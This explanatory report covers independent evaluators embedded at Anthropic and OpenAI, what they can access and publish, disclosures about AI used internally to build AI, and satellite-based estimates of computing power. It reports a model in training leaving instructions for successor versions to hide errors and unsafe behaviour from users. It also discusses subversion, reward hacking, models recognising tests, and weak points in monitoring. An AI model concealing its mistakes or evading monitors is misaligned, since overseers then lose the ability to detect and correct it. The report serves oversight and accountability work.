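A third-party evaluator has a better chance of finding such a fact if it is embedded, meaning that its staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow the pace of AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

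Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. One of them said that the ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

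Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, and that it reserved the right to approve only new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information from reports, not approval over their full text. These replies contradict the story less than they might seem to, because an evaluator can fully control its conclusions and still have to leave out the evidence readers would need to be persuaded.

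On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for how such assessments should work. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a further recommendation, that evaluators would ideally get access to code, including the code used in training, and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

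Training records matter because a finished model can give a misleading impression of how it came to behave well. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the company trained it for that particular test.

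### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the day after METR's proposal. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

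Customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

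This separation makes it easier for Anthropic to open its systems. But METR's great advantage is that it has seen inside several companies, and the separation may make it harder for anyone to notice that two of them are making the same mistake.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

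Few evaluators get such good terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
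| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

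A trial period is a reasonable precaution with an organisation that has never handled a company's secrets. But during the trial, a new evaluator needs the company's permission to publish an unwelcome report, and it depends on the same company to promote it beyond the trial.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a different job. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

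Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developer, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

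METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, including looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI describes this work and a second METR assessment as things it "intends" to do.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs.

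The table sets these four arrangements beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | 4 months | Not reported | 6 weeks from early December | Not reported |
| What they can see | Most internal systems, but not customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant code and data, test results, monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Model internals and training runs |
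| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | None mentioned in Transluce's terms | Not reported |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Not reported | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | Not reported | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |
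| Payment | None | Not reported | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Not reported |

Goodfire differs from the others because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Better interpretability could make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't expect Goodfire's work to serve as an audit.

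### Can OpenAI keep a bad finding quiet?

Press accounts give different impressions of OpenAI's power over the results. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say over much of the investigation. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data from Apollo just because it might make the company look bad. The evaluators' own announcements show that both accounts are partly right.

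Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can publish what it hears from employees only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

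Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo confirms this in the training records, it can publish the conclusion, though OpenAI may be able to remove the records that prove it. If Apollo can't find it in the records and OpenAI won't attest to it, the public would learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

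Transluce faces a stricter rule. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The rule applies to favourable results too, but it would still keep unfavourable ones from the public. At least one of the models Transluce will examine is internal-only. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than OpenAI's management will read them.

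OpenAI therefore can't suppress an Apollo finding just because it is embarrassing, but it can leave readers with little evidence beyond Apollo's own statement. It can also keep everything Transluce learns about internal-only models out of the public report. The terms for METR and Goodfire are vaguer. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI didn't define the "agreed access" that METR will get.

### "Employee-like access"

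In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access". None of OpenAI's published terms comes close to that. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessments are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list of Apollo, one of the evaluators, contacts its team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's Slack, where employees message each other.

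Omitting the messages matters because an evaluator could learn from them that a safety test had gone badly or that somebody had raised a concern and got no answer. Formal documents tend to leave such things out. The rule about unapproved employees is worse, because someone with a serious worry about the company is unlikely to raise it if the evaluator then has to tell the company.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is fair up to a point. Transluce, for example, will see raw chains of thought and internal tests that evaluators generally couldn't see before. It and OpenAI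 have also agreed to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap very well, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without one. OpenAI may also be trying to keep a different promise now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September. Mowshowitz observes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, and suspects OpenAI is retreating from it to the weaker Accord. He is still glad the programme exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one.

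### Grading the arrangements

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to compare these arrangements using four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The proposal calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything significant. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the necessary techniques and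 organisations don't exist.

The evaluators and companies don't appear to have graded their own arrangements, so any placement is a judgement from the published terms:

- METR's work at Anthropic is the best candidate for AAL-2. METR can compare what managers tell it with internal documents and with what other employees say, and it can look at the company's practices as well as its models. The level describes an audit rather than a contract, though, so METR's reports will have to show how much it actually verified.
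- Apollo's access is probably good enough for AAL-2, at least on training and internal use. Its scope isn't, because it covers one kind of risk and OpenAI chooses whom it can talk to.
- METR's assessment at OpenAI has a similar problem. It goes deep into one training run, which can't support conclusions about the whole company.
- Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1, with better access than most evaluators at that level get.
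- Goodfire's work doesn't really belong on the scale.

The *Frontier Risk Report* falls between the first two levels. It covered whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but relied too much on what the companies told METR to be a clear example of that level.

Staff at the evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the many people who wrote the proposal for this scale. The scale is more believable because they had little to gain from inventing one on which their own work mostly scores near the bottom.

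Under the proposal, audit findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks. A six-week pilot can't do much about that. Evaluators who stay inside a company can notice when a new model or a change in its safeguards has made their last report outdated, which may be the biggest advantage of embedding them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

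Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the right to approve individuals would also let a company reject researchers because they ask difficult questions.

Money is the more familiar threat to independence, because an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its risk assessments and relying on donors. In its June report to them, METR said their support had helped it hire researchers, engineers and policy staff. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Among other safeguards, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop around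 for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm.

According to Clubic, Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve. METR can't do most of its best-known work unless companies give it access. It acknowledges that companies have given it free access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model, for its evaluations, research and engineering. The only risk assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights.

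Donations don't solve that problem, and the government institutes have it too. METR offered the silent exit in the *Frontier Risk Report* partly to maintain good relationships with companies.

The new agreements reduce this dependence somewhat by putting some of the evaluators' rights in writing. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined, and can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. These rights make it more embarrassing for a company to obstruct an evaluator during an assessment, but they don't oblige the company to invite the evaluator back.

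### Six people in a large company

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so the examiners work on the premises, where they have a chance of spotting dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is in authority. METR can publish a criticism but can't order Anthropic to fix anything, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners and must answer to the regulator that sent them.

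The small size of evaluation teams is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures that regulators have refined for decades. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Security firms sell this kind of work and benefit from calls for more of it, but Apollo's work at OpenAI supports his argument. Its six people will spend a combined 24 working months there assessing four difficult claims.

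METR in particular has a lot to do, with the team at Anthropic, two planned assessments at OpenAI, reviews of risk reports and possibly another *Frontier Risk Report*. Using AI to read the material helps, but only to a limited extent. In the brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR staff and another researcher delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

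However, a small team can check for misbehaviour without reading every transcript. If a model misbehaves in one of every thousand transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. A few people with good software can review that many. The calculation assumes that the evaluators can sample from all the transcripts and recognise the misbehaviour. If the company selects the transcripts, or leaves out a whole project, a larger sample won't help.

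To find problems that aren't in the transcripts, evaluators need people who know where to look. A company with thousands of employees probably has someone who knows which test the team rushed or which model nobody has mentioned to the evaluators. Six evaluators whom any employee can approach in private may therefore discover more than sixty who can speak only to people on a list.

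## What is known about AI used only inside the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI published far more in 2026 than before about how their staff use AI to build AI. Nearly all the information comes from the companies themselves or from evaluators whose reports the companies can redact, and it covers unreleased models least.

### What a model can do before its release

AI agents now help AI researchers choose ideas to test, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Running time doesn't measure useful work, since a night an agent spends on a failed experiment counts in full, but agents clearly do a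 lot at OpenAI.

Even before any customer has used it, an agent that does this work may be able to change the code and data that shape the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or hacked model in that position could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data.

Honest mistakes matter too, because agents can produce code and experiments faster than people can check them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". They think automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, for example, and a company can watch them continuously in a way human employees wouldn't accept.

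### How long the public waited

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had the model by late February. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company, and that staff then used it widely during the later stages of its development.

Three later Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described them publicly on 5 November. Model 2 was by then at least three months old, and none of the three was on sale.

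On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relays an account by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, of how such results first appeared. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a better model, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a Slack thread. Mathematicians outside OpenAI can check the published proofs, but they can't learn from them what else the model can do.

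These cases can't show how long the typical delay is, because they include only models that a company eventually disclosed or allowed METR to describe.

Important events inside a company may also leave little trace outside it. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power the following week. Work on other models offset about 85% of that decline, so someone monitoring only total computing power would have seen little change.

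### What Charnock and colleagues would ask

Researchers usually define an internally deployed model as one that only its developer can use. Under that definition, a model stops counting once it goes on sale, even if it still writes the company's training code. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition includes models that are also on sale, but it leaves out a powerful model that has just finished training and does no such work yet, though someone could already steal it.

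Their framework sorts the information that developers should disclose into four categories:

| Category | Example question | Risk of answering | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the company's internal AI use goes to internally deployed models? | Rivals learn about its strategy and may speed up their own automation | Publish rough or normalised figures; give details to regulators or under a confidentiality agreement |
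| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | The answer may reveal proprietary methods or attract criticism | Publish a summary; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safeguards | How has the company stress-tested its safeguards? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to evade them | Publish a redacted account; send sensitive documents through secure channels |
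| Governance | Who has access to the models? | The answer may expose weak internal controls, so the company may avoid looking for them | Let third parties review the details confidentially |

They want a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If a company won't answer everything, they would ask first about its safeguards, the behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, the differences between its internal and public models, and the human review of its training pipeline. The last is especially useful because outsiders could track it as a number over time. These answers would add some detail to the periodic summaries under California's SB 53 and the description that the EU's Measure 7.1 requires.

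The framework's main weakness is verification. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish a framework that others can later hold against them. That seems optimistic, since someone would first have to find out what the models did. Under the remedies in the table, developers would also share most of the detail privately, so a lot depends on whether the regulator or evaluator who receives it has time to read it.

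### Who rates the automation of research?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. To reproduce the index, an outsider would need records of the underlying work, the exact criteria for "leading" a task, and enough examples rated by people to tell whether Claude's ratings exaggerate its share.

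In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". It defines this as an AI system that works under human direction on clearly specified research problems, including some that would take an expert a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so the claim is hard to test.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

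OpenAI left out cases where the classifier could not confidently determine the outcome. If agents failed more often in those cases, the true success rate would be lower than the published one. A few outside researchers could check this by grading a random sample of the original sessions by hand, including the uncertain ones. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as they do.

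*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a level at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's index could therefore rise from 26% to 60% without the company breaking any promise about it.

### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR has checked one company's account of its own acceleration. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, looked at results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. This was separate from the work of its embedded team.

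Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. When METR included newer, unreleased models, it estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 1.7, so the two figures don't really conflict. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could have attributed the change to a single jump at Mythos, and that the internal models make this explanation untenable.

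METR's access also let it assess a more dramatic number from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good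 reason not to publish the evidence, but it wouldn't rule out a confidential check by a second evaluator.

The assessment also allowed a rare comparison of Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2.

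In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On 22 November, OpenAI released figures on base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. Frontier developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times notes in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes using them to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards.

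A base model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of text or code. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, that means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. The model that began solving open mathematics problems scored about 0.76, or roughly 47%.

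OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Their calculation excludes an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

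The apparently dramatic change in pace may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the scores may not correct for this.

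According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI concedes that perplexity misses the large gains in capability that come from chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, so an outsider who relied on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between. The score also doesn't show why progress has sped up. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

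OpenAI produced the scores itself. To reproduce them, an outsider would need the base models, the private test code, the method of dividing text into tokens, and some assurance that the code was not in the training data. Microsoft has come closest, running its own MAI-2 Base model on the same test with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that two companies can use the same test, at least when they divide text into tokens in the same way, but it doesn't confirm any of OpenAI's own scores.

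### Fourteen possible measures

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, before most of these disclosures. They consider some of the metrics easy to produce. A company already knows what share of its research budget it spends on computing power, and a rising share could mean that machines are replacing staff. It could also list the actions that AI agents are allowed to take without human approval.

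Other metrics take more work but would reveal more. A company could sample AI-written code and analyses, count the defects, and record whether people found them during review or only after the work was in use. It could also log every time a model tries to sabotage an experiment or hide misbehaviour.

None of these numbers means much by itself. Headcount, for example, could rise even as automation advances, because human researchers become more valuable while a few tasks still require them. But if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more defects, there is good reason to worry. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track several metrics together. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, while independent researchers estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

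Industry-wide totals would protect companies' secrets, but with so few frontier developers, they could also hide a company that was doing badly, so a regulator would still need each company's figures.

### Depending on the company's agent monitoring

A company can count only the sabotage attempts it detects. Evaluators who work from its records have the same problem, as METR did with the incidents that companies reported to it for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Outsiders' knowledge of how AI agents misbehave inside a company therefore depends heavily on how well the company monitors them.

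In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on whether that monitoring will last. It is based partly on 25 interviews with experts from developers, governments, non-profits and universities. The report describes four things overseers can examine: a model's internal computations, chain of thought, actions, and messages to other AI systems. The institute concluded that existing methods largely work on today's models, but that they depend on features that future models may lack, and that newer methods aren't ready to replace them.

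AISI identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. One is already visible, since models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A switch to models that reason entirely in their internal state, instead of in text that people can read, would be more serious. The experts disagreed about whether such models will become dominant, and about whether monitoring and controlling a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely tracks many of the features that oversight depends on.

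A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that the company is catching less of their misbehavior. One of Chan and colleagues' metrics would help distinguish the two. The company would instruct a model to sabotage work in a realistic but isolated copy of its research environment, and measure how often its monitoring catches the attempt.

Outsiders can run similar tests if a company gives them access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. But these tests only measure whether the company would catch the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, and a model that misbehaves without instructions may do something else.

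## What can be seen without a developer's cooperation?

Outsiders can photograph a developer's data centres, test the products it sells and read what it tells investors, all without its permission. They can learn a good deal this way about how much computing power the developer has, but much less about how it uses that power.

### Counting fans from space

AI chips give off a lot of heat, and the equipment that removes it from a large data centre is hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, finds sites through news reports, local permits and satellite images. It tells AI data centres from warehouses by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations.

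Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from a picture to an estimate of power. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that goes to the computers and related equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

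Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 121 chillers on 8 September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment.

To convert megawatts into a number of chips, an outsider has to know or guess which chips are inside. If they are the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, each draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and other equipment, giving about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Cooling for 200 megawatts would then support roughly 96,000 chips. SpaceX later reported about 110,000 for this first cluster in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The estimate from the September picture would have been about 13% too low, though SpaceXAI may have added cooling before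 it switched the cluster on.

Epoch AI's later figures for the site rely on that same filing. By June 2026 it put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, adding 14% for other equipment to the 830 megawatts or more that it inferred for the servers. Its cooling calculation gave about 850 megawatts, and a separate one based on the site's power supply gave about 900. The estimates are reassuringly close, but the highest, which Epoch AI publishes as its headline figure, comes from the company's own statements, and the pictures serve as a check on it.

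Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts from pictures, but its predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling for another, and they noticed only because the answer was absurd for a building of that size.

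Even a rough estimate can show that a claim is exaggerated. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at the site, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt.

### From chips to a training run

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An outsider can turn that into a rough total:

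training computation = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | OpenAI's statement, rounded down |
| Peak speed of each chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Epoch AI's conversion for GB200 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation (share of peak speed achieved) | 40% | Assumption |
| Time | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | Assumption; GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days |

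The estimate is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, 16 times the threshold in California's SB 53. With 60 days, 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, it drops to about 4 × 10²⁶. With 120 days and 50% utilisation, it rises to 2.6 × 10²⁷. Even the low estimate is about four times California's threshold, so anyone who trusts the chip count can be fairly sure that Astra qualifies as a frontier model there.

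The chip count still came from OpenAI, and reports of it were slightly confused. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) took a post by Nvidia's chief executive to mean 100,000 server racks. Each of those racks holds 72 chips, so that would be 7.2 million chips, with about ten times the total computing power that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the count in GPUs, which must be right.

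The same calculation for a whole site gives an upper limit on the size of a training run there. Under the table's assumptions, the roughly 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A run confined to that site could have been any size up to this limit, or there might have been no run at all. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Nobody could tell from an aerial photograph whether a site had spent the month on 23 small experiments, one big run, or answering customers' questions. Nobody could tell whose work it was either, and Colossus 2 has several users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

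More computing capacity doesn't guarantee a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI used less computing power for the newer model even though OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in a year. An outsider extrapolating from the growth of OpenAI's data centres would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 used more.

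No detailed public estimate of training computation appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same summary listed a smaller site than Colossus 2 as the largest data centre, so it may have been out of date. An informal calculation on the page of *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong forum post, put Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations. It multiplied a guessed number of chips by 40% utilisation and three months, much as the table does for Astra, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the guesses were accurate.

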